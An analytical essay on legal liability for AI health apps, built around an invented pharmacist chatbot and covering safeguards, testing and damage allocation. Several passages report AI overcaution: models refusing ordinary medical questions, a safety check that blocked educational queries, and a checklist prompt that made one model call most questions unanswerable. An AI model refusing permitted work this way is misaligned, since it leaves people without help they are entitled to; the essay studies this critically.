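Developers sometimes have no right to read their customers' traffic. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept API messages for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could have it keep none. If the customer is a clinic or an insurer, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets the developer use patients' information only as its contract and the law allow. In Europe, a company that processes personal data for a customer must normally follow that customer's instructions, and health data has extra protection.

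A developer can also be sued for monitoring too much. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let callers sue Google under the state's wiretapping law for allegedly using AI to listen to their customer-service calls with other companies. The judge found it enough at that stage that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes.

These limits are weaker for the PillGuide developer than they first appear. The start-up bought access on the developer's standard terms, which could have allowed safety checks. A system prompt such as "act as a clinical pharmacist" contains no patient information, and software could scan it as the request arrives and store only a note that the account needs a review. The developer would need to read conversations only in the few cases where the prompt leaves doubt, and even then it could ask the customer for examples instead.

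Outsiders can't see which health conversations AI companies flag internally. DeVerna and colleagues want companies to disclose this, and want authorities to collect and investigate harmful conversations much as they do reports of drug side effects. This would help a developer learn from injuries that its competitors' customers caused. It would also mean sharing more sensitive health data, so the researchers want strict rules on who may see it.

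### What to do about a flagged app

Once a review confirms that an app breaks the rules, the model developer can write to the builder, limit the account or close it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also describes a less drastic option, in which OpenAI inserts its own instructions above the app builder's, possibly without the builder knowing. A developer could use such instructions on a flagged account to make the model tell every user who asks about combining medicines to check with a pharmacist first. The app would keep working during any dispute between the two companies.

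When a developer gives every flagged health app the same instruction, adding it to a customer's app seems a poor reason to say the developer took part in the app's design. A lawyer might worry that a court would say so anyway, which would help an injured user under the component supplier rule, but that would penalize the developer for taking a precaution.

Suspension takes effect immediately and costs the developer little beyond the lost fees. It is less effective against a start-up whose product is mostly a prompt, which can move to a competitor's model in an afternoon. A mistaken suspension can also hurt people, for example if a hospital's pharmacists lose a tool in the middle of a shift. It would be reasonable to suspend an app at once if it is giving plainly dangerous advice, and otherwise to set a short deadline and keep the inserted instruction in place until then.

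### Notice of model changes

A new model that improves most answers may make some worse. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That notice gives an app builder time to test the replacement, provided both versions stay available during the period, but no guidance on what to look for.

OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, a product announcement from November 2026, promises improved clinical answers. A start-up that answers questions about medicines needs to know whether the improvement covers drug interactions. A developer that had run the 2,300-question test on both versions could include the two error rates in its email to customers. It should also warn the builder of a health app before moving the app to a new version, even if the builder used an undated model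 name.

### Models that anyone can download

In the open-weight variant of PillGuide, the developer cannot scan requests or close the start-up's account. The start-up can also train away the fixed behaviors. Williams and colleagues note that companies that modify a model may unintentionally weaken its safety features, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every change. They favor some duties on original developers to reduce these risks, but warn that such duties could make developers too restrictive.

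The developer has to take its precautions before release, because copies already downloaded will stay in use even if it later publishes a correction and a better version. It can run health tests and publish the results, including the weak ones. It can also fine-tune a few copies itself, for example on a thousand ordinary pharmacy questions, and check whether the model still warns about dangerous drug combinations and still tells people to go to the emergency department. If these mild changes remove the warnings, the developer should fix the problem before release or tell people who download the model.

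### When refusing does more harm

Scott Winters, the pastor suing OpenAI, wants the court to order built-in refusals to diagnose or treat. A model that refused every medical question would avoid wrong answers but would also withhold correct ones. DeVerna and colleagues note that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who face language barriers or have no access to care. Askell and Carlsmith count poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" among the failures Anthropic wants to avoid.

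In the invented PillGuide example, refusing to answer could endanger more people than answering. At the rates assumed earlier, 10,000 people a year ask the app about a dangerous pair, and it wrongly reassures 100 of them. If the model refused to answer all these questions, it would not wrongly reassure those 100, but it would also not correctly warn the other 9,900. If only 2% of the 10,000 then took the tablets without asking anyone else, 200 people would be in danger instead of 100.

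Refusal is also an imprecise control. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a study of questions about eating disorders, found that none of the tested models refused consistently in risky situations, and that the wording of a request affected whether they did. Stricter instructions may not help much. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells dangerous requests from harmless ones.

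Some of the instructions in that study tell the model to answer the safe part of a request and decline the rest. For drug combinations, a model could name the interactions it identifies, state that it may have missed one, and tell the user not to start the second medicine until a pharmacist has checked. A developer could make that advice a fixed behavior. People whose medicines are compatible would have to make an extra phone call, but PillGuide's user would have had a reason to call a pharmacy before he took the Paxlovid.

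## Controls to expect from the app builder

The start-up behind PillGuide can't retrain the model it rents, but it chose to answer questions about medicines, and it controls nearly everything between the model and the user. A careful builder would decide which questions the app should answer before writing any software.

### Deciding what the app may answer

A narrow scope makes the later steps easier because the start-up has fewer kinds of question to test. PillGuide could tell people whether two named medicines interact, and leave out questions about doses, children's medicines, pregnancy and whether to stop a prescription.

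General AI models can approve too much of an ordinary painkiller, even though the limits are printed on the box. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, to eight models. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the product labels prohibit. Some of these approvals would have hurt nobody, because the label for Extra Strength Tylenol sets a limit of 3,000 mg a day and the general maximum is 4,000 mg. But GPT-4o-mini also approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, which is double the limit for a single dose.

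The right scope also depends on what the app asks its users. Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGuardBench* that 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with weak kidneys or someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. An app that never asks about kidneys can report that a reference lists no interaction between two drugs, but it has no basis for telling a particular user that the drugs are safe for them.

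A limit on scope fails if it exists only in a planning document and the model still answers everything. The start-up can check this by counting the out-of-scope questions in its logs that received an answer. A limit that is too strict also causes problems. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system with a safety check that compares drugs with the patient's condition. When the developers extended the check from writing tasks to every task, the system's score on a 50-question test fell by 13.8 percentage points because the model began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug.

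### Choosing a model

A good overall score can mislead a builder as easily as a developer. In the painkiller test, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were right about equally often (53.0% and 54.3%), but Qwen approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model tested and the best of the eight at recognizing when a question lacked a necessary fact, approved 14.9%. The start-up should therefore compare how often models make the mistake it most fears, which for PillGuide is calling a dangerous pair safe.

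A model trained on medical text isn't necessarily better. Khosravi and colleagues tested models on 5,001 prescription cases, each with a patient profile. Removing the profile hardly changed the accuracy of models that hadn't been trained on such cases, including Google's medical model MedGemma. Training on them helped a great deal. Qwen3-14B went from catching 83.2% of unsafe prescriptions to 96.0%, and its false alarms on safe ones fell from 15.0% to 7.2%. Because an AI model generated the cases from drug references, real patients would probably be harder to assess.

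The builder should also check when the model's training data ends. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that language models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. A few dozen questions about recently approved drugs would expose this weakness. A confident answer about a drug that came out after the training data ends is a warning sign.

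### Writing the system prompt

PillGuide's prompt should describe the app as software, tell the model that its users are patients, and require it to ask for missing facts. The start-up would lose only some marketing appeal by dropping the pharmacist role, and it would remove a likely breach of California's AB 489 and a reason for users to trust the app too much.

Kousar and colleagues tested a prompt with a checklist that told the models to consider the drug's strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. With the checklist, all eight models approved fewer prohibited doses, with a median fall of 9.2 percentage points, and became better at noticing missing facts. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving prohibited doses altogether, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9% because it now called most questions unanswerable. It would have scored 32.2% by always answering yes. A start-up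 that measured only dangerous approvals would miss this problem, so it should also count how often the app declines a question that contains all the necessary facts.

### Looking drugs up in a database

Language models are unreliable at spotting interactions in long lists of medicines. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B on 250 lists of four to six drugs, each containing one interacting pair. The models found the pair in 69% to 80% of the lists and missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that patients should never combine. The researchers note that conventional software finds every interaction in its own database when somebody looks it up. The models tested are now old, and current ones should do better, but a database still gives the same answer every time.

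A database can't interpret a worried person's message, however. Kousar and colleagues also built a checker that used fixed rules and no language model. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got 34.2% of those right. PillGuide should therefore use the model to pick the drug names out of the message and ordinary software to convert brand names to ingredients and look up the pair. The app should then show the database's warning in fixed words that the model can't soften.

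This design fails when the software doesn't recognize a drug name. If a user misspells verapamil and the lookup returns nothing, the app must report that it couldn't check, because "no interaction found" would falsely reassure the user. The start-up can spot this problem early by tracking the share of drug names the software fails to match.

The evidence is much weaker for letting the model search a library of medical documents. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged the passages that such searches returned for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. With the passages attached, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were fully factual fell from 68% to 62%. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about whether poison ivy is contagious with material about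 the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

Better searching and filtering helped the weaker models. For GPT-5.4, ordinary document search lowered accuracy on published clinical cases by 5.0 points, and with the improved version it was still about 1 point less accurate than with no search. Strong models have already learned much of what the usual medical libraries contain. Kim and colleagues still see a use for search where a model can't have learned the information, such as a new guideline or a patient's own records. A wrong answer with a citation looks well supported, so the builder has to run the same questions with and without the documents and read a sample of the passages the search returned.

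Too many warnings are also a problem. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, 2026) asked ChatGPT-5 to list only major or forbidden interactions among the medicines of 101 intensive-care patients. It produced 726 alerts. UpToDate, a widely used reference with a rule-based checker, rated only 80 of those interactions as serious and didn't list 349 of them. UpToDate isn't infallible, but a patient who sees six alarms at every visit will probably stop reading them. Doctors already override as many as 95% of the alerts from conventional software, according to research cited by Ong, Jin and colleagues (*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, 2025). PillGuide should therefore reserve its strongest warning for pairs in the database's top categories.

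### What the check is worth

The earlier PillGuide example applied Judge Hand's formula to 200,000 questions about drug pairs. Suppose the app has since grown and answers two million medication questions of every kind each year, and that one question in 200,000 leads to an injury costing $100,000. A database check now costs $150,000 a year, including the license and the staff to maintain it. It prevents only 70% of the harm, because some users will leave out a drug and some injuries don't involve interactions. A second app has the same error rate but answers only 20,000 questions a year.

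| | PillGuide | Small app |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected injuries a year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm a year | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm the check prevents | $700,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of the check | $150,000 | $150,000 |

PillGuide's omission looks negligent, because the check would cost less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent. This holds even if the assumptions are far off. The check would still be worth buying if it prevented only 16% of the harm, or if only one question in 900,000 led to an injury.

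For the small app, the same check would cost more than 20 times what it saves, so leaving it out doesn't look negligent. Each question carries 50 cents of expected harm, of which the check removes 35 cents, so it pays for itself at

$150,000 / $0.35 ≈ 429,000 questions a year

The small app's builder should still take some precautions. The builder could pay a pharmacist $1,200 for two days' work on a list of the most dangerous drug combinations. If the list prevented even a quarter of the harm, it would save $2,500 a year. A database supplier might charge per lookup instead of per year. The builder could also refer users to a pharmacy for every question about combining medicines, though some would then take the tablets without asking anyone.

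Someone who asks the small app about Paxlovid faces the same risk as someone who asks PillGuide, and may find it odd that the law requires less of the smaller company. If the small app also calls itself a pharmacist, a court could hold it to a pharmacist's standard of skill, which is the same however few customers the app has. Its builder couldn't excuse the lack of a check by showing that similar apps don't have one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

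### Sending questions to a person

Some messages shouldn't wait for a model's answer. *ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant that screens each message in two stages. Simple rules, which take less than a thousandth of a second, stop messages that mention a medicine close to a self-harm term before they reach the language model. A trained classifier then sorts the remaining messages into nine types, to catch dangerous ones that contain no alarming words. PillGuide could do the same, as long as it shows the person an emergency number or a crisis line rather than just blocking the message.

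Rules miss anything nobody anticipated when writing them. *RxSafeBench* (2025), a test built on 2,443 simulated consultations, found that models struggle most when a risk is implied instead of stated. A user who writes "I feel floaty since the second tablet" may need an ambulance as much as one who reports low blood pressure. To find these failures, the start-up has to test many rewordings of its emergency messages and have a clinician read a random sample of the messages the software let through.

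Clinician review helps less than people tend to assume. Ong and colleagues gave six hospital pharmacists 40 written cases containing 91 prescribing errors. The pharmacists found 61% of the errors with a language model's help and 46% alone, though the difference was not statistically significant in this small study. Even with the model, they missed 34% of the errors that could cause serious harm. They found fewer of the wrong doses with the model (43%) than without it (52%), perhaps because its mistakes misled them. A 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, which *MDIA* cites, found that a model detected every case with a clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9% of them.

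Pharmacist review is also expensive. With the database check in place, $300,000 of PillGuide's yearly harm remains. At three minutes an answer, reviewing all two million would take 100,000 hours, roughly the work of 50 full-time pharmacists, and cost $7.5 million at $75 an hour. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take 1,000 hours and cost $75,000. If those 20,000 answers accounted for half of the remaining harm and the pharmacist caught two-thirds of it, the review would save $100,000, more than it cost. If the software chose the answers at random, the review would save only $2,000. The value of review therefore depends mostly on how well the software selects the riskiest answers.

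Keeping the pharmacist attentive would be harder than paying for her time. On these figures, she would read 80 answers a day, and only one or two a year would have led to an injury, so almost anyone would start to skim. The start-up could measure this by planting known errors, as suggested earlier, and should show her the database result and the user's full message alongside the draft answer. It must also decide what happens at night. PillGuide's user had the tablets in his hand, so the app would have to tell him not to take the second medicine until she replied.

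### Why a disclaimer is weak

A disclaimer is very easy to add, and Sharma and colleagues recommend requiring one in every medical answer. The builder has to add it because models differ widely in how often they include one. *Curbside Chatbots* found that only 21% of answers to questions about psychiatric medication included a statement that the model was unqualified or was not a doctor. One model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included such a statement in 91% of all its answers.

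A standard line appears under good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart. On the figures above, PillGuide's users would have to call a pharmacist 200,000 times to prevent one injury. People reasonably don't do that, especially when they opened the app to avoid calling.

A general notice that AI can make mistakes may do little to protect users. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) divided 603 American adults into six groups, most of which read a misleading article on economics that ChatGPT had largely written. One group also saw ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, which did not significantly change their trust in AI or the article's influence on them. In a second experiment, a correction of the article's specific claims did reduce its influence. People may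 be more careful about their health than about economics, so these results apply only partly to health advice.

For *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about health problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Depending on the case, 50% to 89% of people would have sought a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% after an answer without one. The researchers didn't vary the disclaimer separately from the rest of the answer, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Depending on the answer, 11% to 36% of participants agreed that a wrong answer was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the particular symptom and tell people what to do. For PillGuide, that means a message that appears only when the database finds a problem, names both drugs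 and tells the user to call a pharmacist before taking the second.

Courts may not give a general disclaimer much weight either. DeVerna and colleagues report that in May 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that advising users to verify the results relieved Google of responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not injuries, but a health app would make the same argument.

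### Testing with written questions and with people

Like the layer-by-layer rerun, written tests should ask each question many times, but they also need to check that the answers are correct, because a model can be consistently wrong. In the painkiller study, GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model, giving its usual answer 93.6% of the time, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions. The tests should also include safe combinations that look dangerous, as about half of the safe cases in *MedGuardBench* did. Otherwise, an app that warned about everything would get a perfect score.

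The start-up then needs to test the app with ordinary people, since Bean and colleagues found that people using a model can do far worse than the model alone. PillGuide could show 100 people photographs of the medicines in an invented patient's cupboard, tell them they have caught Covid, and ask what they would take after using the app. The start-up would look for people who choose a dangerous pair of medicines even after the app answers correctly, which testing the model alone can't reveal. If none of the 100 chose the dangerous pair, the start-up could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of similar people would. Such a test needn't be expensive. Denecke and Gabarron recruited their 115 participants in two days for 1,500 Swiss francs, though a supervised session with the app would cost more than an online survey.

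### Logging and retesting

The start-up should routinely log everything needed to rerun a user's question. Xu proposes a similar audit trail for hospitals, secured against tampering, that would also record what the clinician did with the answer. Medicine lists reveal a lot about people, so the start-up should encrypt the logs, delete them after a fixed period and give users their own copies on request.

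Logs are useful only if someone reads them. PillGuide could also run 300 known dangerous pairs through the whole app every night. If it normally misses about three, ten misses in one night would be a clear sign that something had changed. The cause might be outside the start-up's control. Ceylan and colleagues used the same prompt and settings for two weeks and still could not confirm that OpenAI had kept the underlying model constant. Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with and without documents whenever the model, the search software, the library or the purpose of the app changes.

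### Correcting the harm

If the nightly test shows that the app's software has not recognized the name Paxlovid since an update nine days earlier, the start-up should switch off answers about the drug at once, then search its logs for everyone who asked about it. A message telling those people that the app failed to check their medicines, and naming the drugs, is the kind of specific correction that worked in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment. The 1998 Restatement supports sending it, because a seller who learns of a substantial risk after the sale may have to warn customers if it can identify them and the risk justifies the cost. An app with user accounts can identify and warn its users at almost no cost.

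The start-up should also tell the database supplier or the model's developer if the fault is in their product, because other apps may have the same fault and nobody outside these companies is likely to notice it. DeVerna and colleagues write that users have no channel for reporting harm from AI health advice, so PillGuide needs its own report button and someone to read the reports.

If a start-up fixes its app after someone is harmed, federal courts generally don't let the injured person use the repair to prove that the earlier version was negligent or defective. Most states have a similar rule for negligence. California allows such evidence in strict liability cases, so a repair carries somewhat more legal risk there. Leaving the fault in place would be much riskier, since the next person harmed by the app's answer about Paxlovid could show that the company already knew about the problem.

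## Dividing the damages

A jury looks at the precautions each party skipped when it divides the blame. Suppose PillGuide's user goes to trial in an American court, and in this version of the case the collapse in his blood pressure permanently damaged his kidneys. The jury values his loss at $1,000,000, with $600,000 for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and $400,000 for pain and distress. It divides the fault as follows.

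| Party | Share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 55% | It offered medical answers directly to patients, wrote the pharmacist prompt and left out an affordable check |
| Model developer | 25% | Its servers received that prompt with every question, and it neither acted on it nor published its model's error rate |
| Store | 10% | It listed a pharmacist app without testing it |
| User | 10% | He took leftover prescription tablets without reading the leaflet or calling a pharmacy |

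The shares are invented, and another jury could easily give the start-up 40% or 70%. They apply only if the developer's three older defenses have failed and Section 230 doesn't protect the store. The start-up has run out of money, but the developer and the store can both pay.

### The user's own share

Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. California dropped this rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and nearly all states now use some form of comparative fault, which reduces the award by the victim's share. PillGuide's user can therefore recover at most $900,000. Many states also refuse any award to a victim whose share reaches a cutoff, usually 50% or 51%. With a 50% cutoff, he would be entitled to $510,000 if the jury assigned him 49% of the fault and nothing if it assigned him 50%.

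Maryland's highest court kept the contributory negligence rule in *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013). A Maryland patient who was 10% at fault would lose a negligence claim entirely. He would therefore have a strong reason to argue that PillGuide is a product, because contributory negligence generally isn't a defense to strict liability there.

### When the start-up can't pay

If all three companies could pay, the user would collect $900,000 in almost every state. The states differ mainly on who bears the loss when one of the companies can't pay.

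In states such as Kansas, each defendant owes only its own percentage of the damages. The developer pays $250,000 and the store pays $100,000, so the user collects $350,000. He does not recover the start-up's $550,000 share or the $100,000 for his own fault.

Under **joint and several liability**, he can collect the whole $900,000 from any one company, even the store with its 10% share. The company that pays can then recover part of the money from the others, but it can't recover anything from a start-up with no assets.

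**Joint liability above a threshold.** Texas makes a defendant liable for the whole award only if its share is more than 50%, and Pennsylvania generally sets the threshold at 60%. PillGuide's user still collects $350,000, the same as in Kansas, because only the start-up meets the threshold in Texas and nobody does in Pennsylvania.

**Reallocation.** The other parties take over the missing share in proportion to their own fault. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, includes the victim in this. The developer, the store and the user have 45 points of fault between them, so the developer's new share is

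25 / 45 ≈ 55.6%

The store and the user each end up with about 22.2%. The user collects about $778,000.

California's Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, keeps joint liability for economic loss but limits each defendant to its own share of everything else. The user can collect 90% of his economic loss ($540,000) from either solvent company. For pain and distress, he can collect only the developer's 25% and the store's 10%, which come to $140,000, bringing his total to $680,000.

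The table assumes that the developer and the store divide any shared payment between them in proportion to their fault, 25 to 10.

| Rule | Developer pays | Store pays | User collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share only | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Joint and several | $642,857 | $257,143 | $900,000 |
| Reallocation | $555,556 | $222,222 | $777,778 |
| California's split | $485,714 | $194,286 | $680,000 |

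The California figure could be lower. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), an appeals court made a driver who was partly at fault for his own injury share the shortfall left by an insolvent defendant. If a court treated the PillGuide user's economic loss the same way, the user would collect about $607,000.

Proposition 51 was a reaction to plaintiffs who sued "deep pocket" defendants with little connection to the accident. That complaint has some force here, since joint liability would charge the developer more than two and a half times its own share. But several liability would leave a man with 10% of the fault to absorb the start-up's entire 55%, though he was far less able than the developer to find out whether the start-up was careful or solvent. Reallocation looks like the fairest of these rules because it divides the shortfall among everyone who contributed to the accident.

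### California's exception for one defective product

Shawn Wimberly was badly hurt when the fork of his mountain bike broke. Derby Cycle had distributed the fork, which a Taiwanese company had welded badly. The jury awarded him $105,168 for economic loss and $300,000 for non-economic loss. Derby wanted the jury to compare its fault with the welder's, which might have freed it from paying any of the $300,000. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp* (1997), a California appeals court held that Proposition 51, which limits each defendant's liability for non-economic loss to its share of the fault, doesn't apply when one defective product is the only cause of the injury. Strict liability makes every company in the chain of distribution liable for the whole loss whether or not it was careless, so there is no fault to compare. Derby could seek reimbursement from the other companies afterwards.

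PillGuide's case differs slightly because its user is partly at fault. Under a footnote in *Wimberly* that addresses this situation, the jury would set the victim's share of fault and treat the companies in the chain as a single unit. PillGuide's unit would owe 90% of both kinds of loss, or $900,000, and the user could collect all of it from any solvent member. That is $220,000 more than he would get under the ordinary California split.

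The exception helps the user only if a company with money belongs to the chain, and the developer belongs only if the user gets past the component supplier rule. If the developer was merely careless, for example because it ignored its own filters, the start-up might be the only strictly liable company, and the user would again collect $680,000. The component supplier rule can therefore affect how much he collects even when he also wins on negligence.

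Another appeals court followed *Wimberly* in *Bostick v. Flex Equip* (2007), a case about a weight machine, although a concurring judge disagreed. The exception doesn't cover every strict liability claim. In *Arena v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1998), a court applied Proposition 51 to a worker's strict liability claim over asbestos. Asbestos workers often breathe dust from several companies' products, so a court can compare separate products. A model inside an app looks more like the weld inside Wimberly's fork. *Arena* would matter more if PillGuide's user had also asked an unrelated chatbot and received the same wrong answer.

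Under joint liability, settling with one company usually doesn't change the total the injured person collects. Wimberly had settled with the welder for $135,000, and the court subtracted all of it from what Derby owed. If PillGuide's store settled for $40,000, the developer would owe the remaining $860,000. In a state where each company owes only its own share, the same settlement would cost the user $60,000, because he couldn't collect the rest of the store's $100,000 share from anyone.

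### With a pharmacist, and with a downloaded model

In the pharmacist variant, the jury might give the start-up 50%, the pharmacist 30%, the developer 10%, and the store and the user 5% each. The pharmacist gets a large share because she could have caught the mistake from memory. The start-up keeps most of its share because it set her workload and left out the database check. The developer's share falls because its customer was following the usage policy and the developer had some reason to rely on a professional, but it still gets 10% for not telling the pharmacist how often its model misses serious interactions. The store and the user get only 5% each because the licensed reviewer gave them more reason to trust the app.

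The start-up is also liable for the pharmacist's share. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold. PillGuide's start-up would reach 80% in the same way, but the user can't collect damages from it if it is bankrupt. He may have a better chance of collecting from the pharmacist, who is personally liable for her own mistake and may have malpractice insurance.

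In the open-weight variant, the jury might assign the start-up 75%, the company that trained the model 5%, and the store and the user 10% each. Compared with the main case, 20 points move from the original developer to the start-up because the start-up's fine-tuning caused most of the errors, and the developer could neither see the app nor shut it down. The developer still bears 5% because its original model sometimes made the same mistake. The store's and the user's shares don't change because they acted as they did in the main case.

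| What the user collects from solvent parties | Own share only | Joint and several | Reallocation | California's split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | $350,000 | $900,000 | $778,000 | $680,000 |
| Pharmacist with insurance | $450,000 | $950,000 | $900,000 | $750,000 |
| Pharmacist who can't pay | $150,000 | $950,000 | $750,000 | $630,000 |
| Open-weight model | $150,000 | $900,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

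The open-weight case is the hardest for joint liability, because a company with 5% of the fault would pay $300,000, six times its own share, even after splitting the damages with the store. It is also the riskiest for the patient. If the jury clears the original developer and Section 230 protects the store, the only defendant left is the bankrupt start-up, and the patient collects nothing under any of these rules.

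### How mock jurors divide fault

Real juries may be less orderly than these tables suggest. In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 participants to each judge two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss: a kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that ended in kidney damage, a leaked manuscript and deleted business records. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI can't bear legal fault. Before the last round, they read about rules for dividing damages, and a calculator showed them how much each party would owe.

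The earlier range of 27% to 73%, for answers that moved the AI's blame to the victim or the user, comes from two ways of counting. If the company should have absorbed all of the AI's share, blame was misplaced in 71 of 97 answers. If it was acceptable for everyone's share to grow in proportion, blame was misplaced in 26 of 95. One participant gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%, which is misplaced blame under both counts.

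The same shift could reduce the damages PillGuide's user receives. Suppose jurors first assign 20% of the responsibility to the AI, 44% to the start-up, 20% to the developer, and 8% each to the store and the user. If they then spread the AI's 20% in proportion, the shares match those in the main case. If they give all of it to the user, his share becomes 28% and his maximum award drops from $900,000 to $720,000. Lawyers for an injured patient should make sure jurors know from the start that they can't assign the AI a share.

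Knowing the financial consequences changed few answers. Some rules have a cutoff at which a victim loses everything or a company becomes liable for the whole award. Among participants who had read about such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the cutoff in the last round, compared with 3 of 131 answers from participants who hadn't. Nine of the ten crossings favored the victim. One participant cut the victim's share of the responsibility from 50% to 49%, which saved his claim.

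Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could impose joint and several liability on companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to trigger it. The evidence is moderately good, though the study could have missed small effects. Such a law would protect PillGuide's user if the start-up went bankrupt. It wouldn't help when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim, because the victim's share is deducted from the award first.

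The participants were all fluent English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, which isn't true of most juries. They read a paragraph about each accident online, without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with anyone. The accident most like the PillGuide case involved a weight-loss plan, and with the AI excluded, participants gave the victim an average of 64% of the fault. But the AI's advice there was safe, and the man ignored a warning about his kidneys. PillGuide gave its user dangerous advice and no warning, so that user's share should be much smaller.

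The study also gives no evidence on how to split damages between developer and deployer, the question that matters most for PillGuide, because one company filled both roles in every accident. Nguyen and colleagues left this question out, reasoning that the two can settle it by contract.

### What contracts can move

Companies can bargain over who bears a loss in the end, but their bargain doesn't normally bind a patient who never agreed to it. Even when a customer has signed a contract limiting liability, the limit may not apply in a product liability case. In *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), a car dealer had limited its liability in the sales contract, but the California Supreme Court held that the limit didn't affect a strict liability claim over faulty brakes. The court reasoned that manufacturers and dealers could "adjust the costs of such protection between them".

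Companies make most of these adjustments through three kinds of contract terms. A disclaimer states that the seller promises nothing about quality, a cap limits what the seller owes its customer, and an indemnity obliges one company to cover the other's losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the October 2023 terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is". Four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid. Anthropic had the broadest indemnity, which required businesses to cover essentially any claim related to their use of its models, even if they had broken no rules.

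Developers have since taken on more responsibility for some risks. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, promised in late 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims. Those promises don't cover claims from patients who took the wrong tablets. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) cites market research in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% promised that their product complied with regulations. The figures cover AI vendors in general, not just model developers or health products.

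Suppose the start-up is solvent and pays the user his $900,000. Without a cap, it would normally recover $250,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the store, and bear $550,000 itself. Now suppose PillGuide pays the developer one cent for each of its two million questions a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. The start-up would then recover only $20,000 from the developer and bear $780,000. If it had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would lose even that $20,000 and have to repay whatever the developer paid the user directly.

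The start-up's promise to indemnify the developer is worth very little if the start-up is bankrupt, which is when the developer most needs it. Legislation can also limit indemnities. Colorado's new AI law voids certain ones in discrimination cases, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void them for the most powerful models.

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests a better starting point. A supplier would be responsible for risks in producing the AI's work, and a customer for its own instructions, its changes and any human review it promised but skipped. Under such a contract, the developer would pay for errors the model makes on its own, and the start-up would pay for those its prompt adds. The layer-by-layer rerun would supply the numbers for this split. However, Morgan Lewis notes that broad disclaimers remain common for standardized AI products,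 and a small start-up that accepts a developer's terms online can't negotiate them.

The start-up's own terms are different because PillGuide's user may have become a party to them when he opened the app. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital patient's waiver of the right to sue for negligence. A court might also refuse to enforce such a waiver in a pharmacist app. It is more likely to enforce an arbitration clause. In 2024 a federal court paused *Battle v. Microsoft*, a suit over false statements by the Bing chatbot, so that the dispute could go to arbitration. Arbitration usually means a private hearing with no jury, but it doesn't by itself move the loss from the company to the patient.

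### Insurance

If the start-up had a $1 million insurance policy that covered the accident, the user would collect $900,000 under every rule above. The choice between state rules matters only because companies like PillGuide may have neither money nor insurance.

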